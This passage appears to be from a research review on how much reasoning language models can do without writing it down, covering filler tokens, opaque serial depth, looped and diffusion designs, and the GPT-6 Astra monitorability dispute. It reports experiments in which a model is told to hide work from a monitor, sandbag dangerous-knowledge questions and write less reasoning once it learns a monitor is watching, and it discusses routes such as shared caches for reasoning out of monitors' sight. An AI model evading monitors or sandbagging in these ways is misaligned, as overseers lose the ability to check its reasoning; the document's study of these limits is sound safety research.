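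- adding a number to one fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- naming a letter in a word the model must first recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- solving a short system of equations.

In one of the equation problems, the prompt sets bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to work out that cad is 79 and the answer is 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. Unlike the other tasks, this one doesn't require recalling facts.

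| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Two facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter in a recalled word | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Kimi K2's equations were slightly easier than DeepSeek V3's, so the last row doesn't compare the two models directly. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences gave scores about 10 points lower on the first task. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the filler to work on the question.

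The experimenters supplied the filler in these tests, but a model can also write its own. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in text, to write filler, it did so in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39 per cent with 25 dots and 46 per cent with 25 numbers, compared with 29 per cent without filler.

Filler changed where DeepSeek V3 got its information. At the position where the model produces its answer, most attention goes to the instructions and worked examples in the prompt. Without filler, attention to the question peaked at 15.8 per cent at layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3 or 4 per cent at that layer, while the filler received 13 per cent with 10 dots and 18 per cent with 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another, so they could relay information from the question to the answer.

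Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in the filler. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number appeared mainly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

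On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with or without filler. They all formed at the answer position without filler, but spread over the dots with it. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions, and there is no sign that the model works through the problem dot by dot.

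### Swapping the filler between problems

A value that the lens can detect may have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues used activation patching on the KV cache. They paired problems that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the atomic number of silicon plus 93. They then ran one problem with its question unchanged, but replaced the keys and values at its filler positions with those from the other problem, the donor.

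With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the tokens the model might write next, and it became the model's answer in 13 per cent of 500 pairs. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 and replaced the original answer in 6 per cent of 409 pairs. The model's answer changed in 35 per cent of those pairs, though usually to something other than the donor's.

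The effect also depended on which filler dots were replaced. In problems that added two atomic numbers, replacing all 53 dots moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 where the lens most often found the first number moved it up by 65, while replacing the other 41 moved it up by 12. These results support what the lens showed about where the model stores each number.

These swaps show that the answer depends on what the filler positions contain, but they don't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from extra computation at those positions. The model might collect information at the dots that it would otherwise have taken directly from the question. A swap would then change the answer even if the dots did nothing to improve it.

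### Recovering the hidden values

The lens results above compare the model's states with intermediate values that the experimenters already knew. An overseer wouldn't know them, so Brauer and colleagues also built a method that works without them. They apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers, which gives each token v in the vocabulary a probability p(v). They then subtract that token's average probability across all the problems and add up the differences:

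score(v) = sum over layers and positions of [p(v) − average p(v)]

The subtraction generally removes tokens that are likely for any problem, such as punctuation. Another language model, the judge, receives the 50 highest-scoring tokens, without the question or the answer, and guesses what the first model was working on. The table shows how often the right value was among the top two tokens, and how often it was among the top two guesses of the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the two-fact task, both values had to be in the top two.

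| Task and model | Top two tokens | Judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Recalled word, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Recalled word, Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

The judge helps most when the list contains related words. On the two-fact task, it can match an atomic number to the name of an element. When Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers, its success with DeepSeek V3 fell from 82 to 36 per cent, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still named both correct values 39 per cent of the time, presumably by working back from the names of elements. Some of its success therefore comes from inference rather than from reading the number. The judge added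 almost nothing on the equations, which offer no such context.

All these figures are for problems that the model answered correctly and that had an intermediate value a word or number can express. The method may miss computation in attention patterns or in parts of the vector that the logit lens doesn't convert into words. It also requires access to the model's internal states. The results are good evidence that some hidden computation is readable, but the recovery rates may not apply to problems with less clear intermediate values.

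### Gains without access to the question

The benefit of filler varies a good deal between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. With filler that counted from 1 to 100, seven of them changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
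|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash already solved 96 per cent of the multiplication problems without filler, so it had little room to improve. The largest gain in the full comparison, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is doubtful. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction to answer immediately. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, which may have left mostly easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by starting the answer for the model, and its score with filler then fell from 67 to about 58 per cent.

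The kind of filler mattered too. Of 17 kinds, the ones that most reduced Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples raised it the most when the prompt had five or ten. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 91 per cent to almost zero. This happened because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs, so the drop is not good evidence of how well it can multiply.

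One experiment rules out extra work on the question as the only explanation for the gains. Qwen3-235B solved 57.3 per cent of multiplication problems without worked examples or filler, and 60.9 per cent with filler. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. In a second set of runs, accuracy was 41.8 per cent without filler, 47.2 per cent with filler and 48.8 per cent with filler that was blocked in this way.

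Filler tokens that can't attend to the question can't process it, but they may help by changing how the answer position divides its attention, as an attention sink does, or by increasing the distance between the question and the answer.

This is compatible with the results for DeepSeek V3, because the two experiments used different models and tasks. Even within Qwen3-235B, the cause may vary from task to task. On a third task, counting the variables in a short program, the filler was animal names, and a simple classifier could predict the right answer from the model's states at those names up to 70 per cent of the time. Without filler, its best result was 57 per cent, and chance was 20 per cent. Information about the answer therefore built up over that filler, though the classifier's results don't show that the model used it.

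Training a model to use filler has proved difficult. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and separately by having it imitate examples. Neither method produced a lasting benefit from filler at test time, though reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain kinds of filler. Nobody has yet explained why some commercial models learned to benefit from filler without special training.

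### Time horizons without written reasoning

Accuracy is hard to compare across different sets of problems, but a time horizon puts the results on a common scale. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model solves half the time. When the horizon is measured without a chain of thought, the model must answer immediately.

Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each competition problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. The next step is to fit a curve to the model's results:

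probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the estimated time for a person, b sets how quickly accuracy falls as problems get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the probability is one half. With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems in the three-to-four-minute range.

Greenblatt found that repeats added roughly 0.4 doublings to the horizons of models capable enough to benefit, multiplying them by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Filler had about the same effect in the strongest models. Horizons had been doubling about once a year, so changing the prompt increased them by as much as nearly five months of progress would.

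OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then broke the trend. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* cites early indications that the model's horizon without written reasoning is 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is 3.3 doublings, which would have taken more than three years at the earlier pace.

Subramani first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the test problems, and so wrote 24 new prompts, most of them questions with several hops. One group asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a certain city's airport bears. The descriptions of the city required more and more steps:

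| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 runs of each question, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. The questions were new, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

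The cause of the jump is less clear. Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once for each token. According to Subramani, the longest chain of computation it can do before writing a token is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suggests that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping. Under either explanation, what the model can do without writing grew much faster than the depth of its computation.

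### Limits from an older model or a different test

A limit measured on one model can quickly become outdated. In January 2026, Greenblatt found that four-hop questions were almost out of reach for every model tested, but before the end of the year Astra was answering questions of about that length. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's multi-hop questions, so an overseer can't assume steady growth and add a fixed margin to a measured limit. A single network can also change during training, as image networks do when their effective receptive fields grow.

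The prompt can matter as much as the model. In Baherwani and colleagues' local test, Qwen3.5-397B solved none of the multiplication problems without worked examples and 90.6 per cent with ten examples. Opus 4.5 added pairs of facts correctly 64.7 per cent of the time without examples, and repeating the question five times raised this to 84.7 per cent.

Results also transfer poorly between tasks. DeepSeek V3 gained almost nothing from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems but 30 points on Brauer and colleagues' equations. Opus 4.5 struggled to chain facts from memory. When the prompt contained tables with the facts for each hop, and Greenblatt repeated the problem and the tables, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. Its difficulty with the original questions therefore came at least partly from recalling the facts. Astra's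 30-minute horizon is for competition mathematics, and Astra still fails some multi-hop questions that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

Passing a test shows that a model can compute at least that much without writing it down, but a model that fails may still have the ability and need a better prompt or a more suitable task to show it. Before using the best measured score as a safety limit, an overseer would therefore also need evidence that the tests had come close to the most the model can do.

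## Limits set by the architecture on hidden computation

The architecture sets two upper limits on what a model can compute without writing it down, and they hold for any weights and any prompt. The causal mask and the attention windows limit which earlier tokens can affect the next one. The number of layers limits how long a chain of computation can run before part of it has to appear as text. Tests can only show a minimum for what a model computes without writing it down.

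The limit on what a model can read is almost independent of the limit on its depth. A 60-layer transformer with full attention can read every token in its context window, but what it reads passes through at most 60 layers before the model writes the next token. If designers replace full attention with short windows, the model reads less of the text directly but still has 60 layers. An overseer needs the limit on reading to find out whether a model could have used a password from earlier in a file, and the limit on depth to find out whether it could have worked out a long plan without writing any of it.

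### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* derives the limit on depth from how information moves in a standard transformer. An attention head in layer 20 reads keys and values computed from the output of layer 19, at its own position or an earlier one. Information can therefore cross thousands of tokens in one step, but every step moves it up a layer. It can return to the bottom layer only when the model chooses a token and appends it to the text.

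Suppose a 60-layer model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It runs its layers 1,000 times, so a chain of dependent steps that passes through the written tokens can be up to 60,000 layers long. As with filler tokens, a chain that avoids the written text is at most 60 layers long. Each token that carries results from the last layer back to the first holds far fewer bits than an internal vector has room for.

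The paper concludes that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The architecture supports only the claim about working memory. Whether people can understand the text depends on training. Models learn from human text and so tend to use words in their usual senses, but a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

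Even if both claims hold, some of a model's reasoning can remain hidden. The text only has to contain enough of the work to connect one forward pass to the next, and the incriminating part may be short enough to fit inside a single pass. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and the paper leaves open whether the most serious ones need a lot. It also points out that models often write out their reasoning when they don't have to. Much of the current success of monitoring may depend on this habit, which further training could weaken without any change to the architecture.

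### Counting the steps

The number of layers is a rough measure of depth, because designers can draw the boundaries of a layer in different places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. They treat the network as a circuit of gates, where each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function such as ReLU to one number. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so a circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. The depth of a network is then

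depth = the smallest longest path among all circuits that compute the same function

The size of the circuits must also be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Otherwise, a huge lookup table with the right output for every possible input could make a long computation look shallow.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth in the circuit between one value that people can read and the next. To calculate it, someone first has to mark which values are readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.

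The algorithm starts at a readable value and works backwards. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among its inputs, and it stops whenever it reaches another readable value. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

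| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | Apply ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a single number, so that layer needs no addition. In the other two rows, adding four numbers takes two steps. The whole network has a depth of at most 9.

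They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, with T as the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the depth of the computation. Doubling it adds 8 steps to the smallest model's 4,490, two for each of its four full-attention layers. The other 22 layers have 512-token windows, so their depth doesn't grow with the text.

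These figures are upper bounds because finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate the depth of one circuit that works, and a shallower one might exist. Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives a depth of 5,728 for the model whose depth they calculated by hand as 4,490.

Even an exact depth would give only the longest chain of steps that the architecture permits, not the amount of hidden reasoning a model does. Trained models often make little use of their later layers. The steps are also much smaller than steps of reasoning. For example, adding 8,192 numbers counts as 13 steps.

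Loose bounds can also mislead people who compare designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their calculator gave one such model a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but the first figure was for a 28-layer network and a text of only 512 tokens. Other Google DeepMind researchers later calculated a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger ordinary version.

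### What counts as a readable step

The result depends heavily on which values count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a value, or considering what training optimised that value to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second suggestion into a rule. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count an output as readable if it meets these conditions:

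- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The set of possible outputs has not grown beyond what the model learned in that way.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as some other kind of data.
- Training does not send gradients back through the output, which would tune it like any other internal state.

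A company can apply this rule before it trains a model, while it can still choose a different design. However, the rule doesn't account for most of what happens during training. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the depth stays the same. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may still be unable to understand them.

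Sheffield and colleagues also allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several gates under the earlier definition. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954 steps, less than half the earlier one. Depths can therefore be compared only if they were calculated with the same method.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

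depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Most of it comes from six large sums in each layer. Three run over the d numbers in a vector, one over the numbers in an attention head, one over the wider vector inside the MLP, and one over the tokens in the text. With 128 numbers per head and an MLP four times as wide as the vector, these sums take 4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 9 steps, and smaller operations add about 8.

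A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has log₂ d = 13 and log₂ S = 17. Each layer then takes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole model 5,160. Only the number of layers changes this figure much:

| Change to the model | Depth | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,160 | – |
| Twice the context | 5,220 | 1% |
| Twice the width | 5,400 | 5% |
| Twice the layers | 10,320 | 100% |

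Ordinary scaling has therefore increased depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find no depth above 17,000 steps among open-weight models that write out their chain of thought. They expect depth to double only every three or four years if current trends continue.

Sheffield and colleagues' measure can also produce a false positive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro normalises small tables of 16 numbers by repeating the same simple calculation many times, which adds about 12,200 steps across its 61 layers. The calculation has no learned weights, so it can't carry out any reasoning. The researchers call this a flaw in their definition.

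### Designs that allow longer hidden chains

The limit on hidden computation is low for a standard transformer because a chain of computation has to pass through a token to continue beyond one forward pass. Some newer designs let information move from one forward pass to the next without becoming a token.

Recurrent layers carry a hidden state from each token to the next, but how much depth this adds depends on how they update the state. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the depth of a recurrent network grows in proportion to the length of the text. This is right for older designs such as LSTMs, which apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token. In Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, however, each update only multiplies the old state and adds something to it, by amounts that don't depend on the state. Two such updates combine into one of the same form, so a circuit can merge 131,072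 of them in 17 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate these designs as only moderately deeper than a standard transformer, even though software usually runs them one token at a time.

Looping a transformer's layers multiplies its depth by the number of loops. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, a 32-layer model looped twice, for example, is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model. The post's larger concern is that loops are easy to add. Huginn, an experimental model trained with an average of 32 loops, also works with 64, whereas adding layers to a finished model is harder.

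Larger looped models have so far used fewer loops. According to the post, Ouro uses four loops and Loopie, the largest model at 20 billion parameters, uses two. These figures come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post's author, who had not read most of the papers.

Continuous latent reasoning extends hidden computation further. A model such as COCONUT, from Meta, feeds its final hidden vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so each reasoning step adds another full forward pass to the hidden chain. Training a model to reason in invented tokens has the same effect on depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, because those tokens never had a human meaning.

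Full-bandwidth transformers, another 2026 proposal, can write ordinary text while also passing along a hidden state. A reader would see a normal chain of thought, but the model could reason through the hidden state across the whole context.

Using the 60-layer model from before, with its forward pass of 5,160 steps, the designs compare roughly as follows:

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
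| Standard transformer | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, 2 loops | 10,320 |
| Looped transformer, 32 loops | 165,120 |
| Continuous latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | about 5 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 131,072 tokens | about 680 million |

A model that stores hidden vectors in a lasting memory and reads them back in later conversations has no fixed limit on its hidden computation, because each conversation can continue a computation that began long before.

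### A diffusion model with partly readable steps

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, writes a block of 256 tokens at once, starting from random tokens and revising the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on its current choice of tokens and, for each position, the average of all candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. These averaged vectors can keep open several possibilities that don't appear in the text, so how much of the computation counts as hidden can depend heavily on whether the vectors are judged readable.

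In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated two bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If nobody can read the vectors, the bound is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If people can read them, the bound is 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The higher figure assumes that the model runs all 48 denoising steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

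To find out which figure applies, they removed everything from the vectors except tokens with a probability above 0.03. The model's scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks didn't fall, so the rest contributed little to its performance on those tasks. They then examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85 per cent matched or resembled a token that ended up within ten places of the same position. Most of the information passed between steps therefore consisted of predictions of the final text.

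DiffusionGemma was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 in tests where another model had to infer what it had done. The tests may overstate how easy it is to monitor, because long answers take many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes the blocks in order like any other language model. Within a block, it can take steps that the finished text doesn't show. When asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3, it sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

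Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth design, because its vectors never had to correspond to anything people can understand. They also doubt that such decoding will keep working as models grow. The experiment is better evidence about this model than the rule is, but a company deciding whether to train a larger one would have only the rule. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how Google trained DiffusionGemma, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make similar vectors much harder to read.

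### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used recurrent depth, also called looping, in part of its network. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

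OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm that Astra is looped, but the published wording of Pachocki's statement doesn't mention looping. Sheffield and colleagues treat the looping as suggested by press reports but unconfirmed.

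Other figures in the discussion are guesses. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* infers three or four loops from Pachocki's statement. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert "a factor of two" into a number of steps.

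A looped model can write a chain of thought like any other model. Some of the alarm came from misunderstanding this, as when Kahn writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers do. A model that does more computation per token may need to write less, but that is also true of a larger model without loops.

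Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the same post, raised the more serious concern that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model whose number of loops is set low for now but could easily be increased later. Whether the number can be increased this way depends on how OpenAI trained Astra, which it hasn't disclosed.

It is also unclear whether a factor of two in depth is small. The post cites experiments on open-weight models in which having 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon a model could reach without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six. The post's author has little confidence in the exact ratio and expects loops to add less than new layers would.

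Researchers also disagree about how low a limit has to be. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 operations, which by Roger's count would allow GPT-3 to loop 250 times. Geoffrey Irving, who has asked circuit complexity specialists about such arguments, reports that a limit on depth helps little unless it is very low. On that view, even a standard transformer may be too deep for the limit to be a strong safeguard.

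### Astra's monitorability results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it is shorter and sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when the two models' chains of thought were equally long, though in a few settings Astra's still omitted what had influenced its answer.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 can. OpenAI told the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

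One experiment tests the text bottleneck fairly directly. OpenAI gave Astra a programming task and told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem and hide the answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them during the programming task, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the hidden work every time, as one would expect if long calculations have to pass through text that people can read. However, the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, and OpenAI instructed Astra to hide its work but did not train it to do so.

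Tasks that need little reasoning gave very different results. When OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to some questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Choosing a wrong answer takes only a short computation, so the architecture doesn't force a model to write anything about it.

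In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every attack until Astra learned that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained none. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control, which grew during reinforcement learning. That statement doesn't cover the jump in Astra's time horizon without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute cautions that its estimate of that horizon may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor to the fall in monitorability, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it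 contributed.

### Caches shared between loops

A small number of loops limits hidden depth only if no loop reads what a later loop stored in the KV cache. In a straightforward looped model, each loop at a new token reads what the same loop stored at earlier tokens. Information then never moves from a later loop back to an earlier one, so if the model has ten loops, its hidden depth is at most ten loops, however long the text is.

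Designers can save memory by making the loops share space in the key-value cache. Suppose a model has ten loops but room for only five sets of keys and values, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first loop reads the result that the sixth loop stored at the previous token. Five more loops can build on that result before the sixth loop stores a new one for the following token. Each token adds about five loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens it could be about 5,000 loops long. The model still has to write the tokens, but they could be filler while the reasoning continues in the cache.

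The paper that introduced Huginn proposes this kind of sharing, and Sheffield and colleagues agree that it would make depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. There is no public evidence that Astra does this. Pachocki's statement would rule it out if "the depth of the computation graph" refers to a whole response, but not if it refers only to a single token.

LatentMathBench, an informal benchmark, tests for signs of such long hidden chains. A model is given a series of random updates to four variables, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1, and must give one final value without any written reasoning. At a 50 per cent success rate, Astra could follow about four times as many updates as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4.

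But Astra could predict the results of some of the long problems using statistical shortcuts, without carrying out every step. Two new versions made this harder, one using only swaps and the other using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models scored lower on these versions, and Astra's lead shrank to about a factor of three. The comparison has no results for Claude models because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

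A lead of this size doesn't require a deeper network. A model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, so 64 swaps need only six rounds. Astra may be better at finding such parallel methods, or may use more of the depth it has. The results show that two models of similar depth can differ greatly in what they compute without writing out steps.

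More disclosure could answer some of these questions. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Companies could express each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same method. This would be more informative than a comparison with GPT-4. Outside evaluators could check the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.

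Redwood Research also asks companies to disclose whether their agents share hidden states, because depth alone may not reveal this. Two agents that exchange parts of their KV caches might add few steps to the longest chain but still pass each other a lot of information that no monitor can read.

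## Whether measured use can limit what a model might be reading

A model with full attention can read every token in its context window, but in *Short-Context Dominance* most of the correct, confident predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. An overseer worried that a model is acting on something 50,000 tokens back might hope to use such measurements to set a tighter limit than the architecture does on what the model could be reading.

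One could argue that if the overseer removes the distant text and the output barely changes, little information passed from that text to the output during the tests, so little will pass when the model is in use. Information theory supports the conclusion about the tests, as long as the overseer measures the change in the right way. Extending that conclusion to later use is much harder to justify, and even a small amount of information can be enough to cause harm.

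### From a change in output to a limit on information

Let p be the full model's probability distribution over outputs, and q the distribution that the same model gives without the distant text. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL(p, q) = sum over outputs y of p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Averaged over many texts, the divergence splits into two parts:

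average KL(p, q) = information + average KL(r, q)

The information here is the conditional mutual information, or how much the output reveals about the distant text to someone who already knows the text the model kept. The distribution r is the full model's average output over all the distant texts that could precede the same kept text. KL divergence is never negative, so the average on the left is at least as large as the information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives the version without kept text, and *Semi-Supervised Disentanglement of Class-Related and Class-Independent Factors in VAE* (2021) derives a conditional form.

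The bound holds for any q, so if the model behaves oddly on the shortened text, the limit becomes looser but never wrong.

Suppose a document has one of two equally likely openings. The full model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time after one opening and 10 per cent after the other, so its answer carries 0.53 bits about which opening it read. If, without the opening, the model answers "yes" half the time, the average KL divergence is also 0.53 bits. If it answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.85 bits, which sets the limit higher than necessary.

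The change in average prediction loss, which most studies of context report, can't replace the KL divergence. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averaging lets better predictions cancel out worse ones, as they largely did when Hu, Huang and colleagues lengthened the context.

### What a small amount of information allows

For a long output, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, measured on text that the full model wrote. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, or about 14 bits, over 10,000 tokens. A random four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so this limit wouldn't rule out an output that revealed a PIN from the distant text. To keep the total below one bit, the average would have to be under 0.00007 nats per token.

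Such a small average is also hard to estimate, because it may come entirely from rare tokens with large effects, like the chapter number in Sun and colleagues' test. If such a token occurs once in every 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 tokens would miss it about three times in four.

One bit is enough to decide between two actions, such as reporting a fault and hiding it. If one of the actions is rare, the average information is even smaller. Suppose an agent hides the fault whenever a certain phrase appears in the distant text, and reports it otherwise. If the phrase appears in a share s of conversations, the action carries

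−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits on average.

| How often the phrase appears | Information per conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
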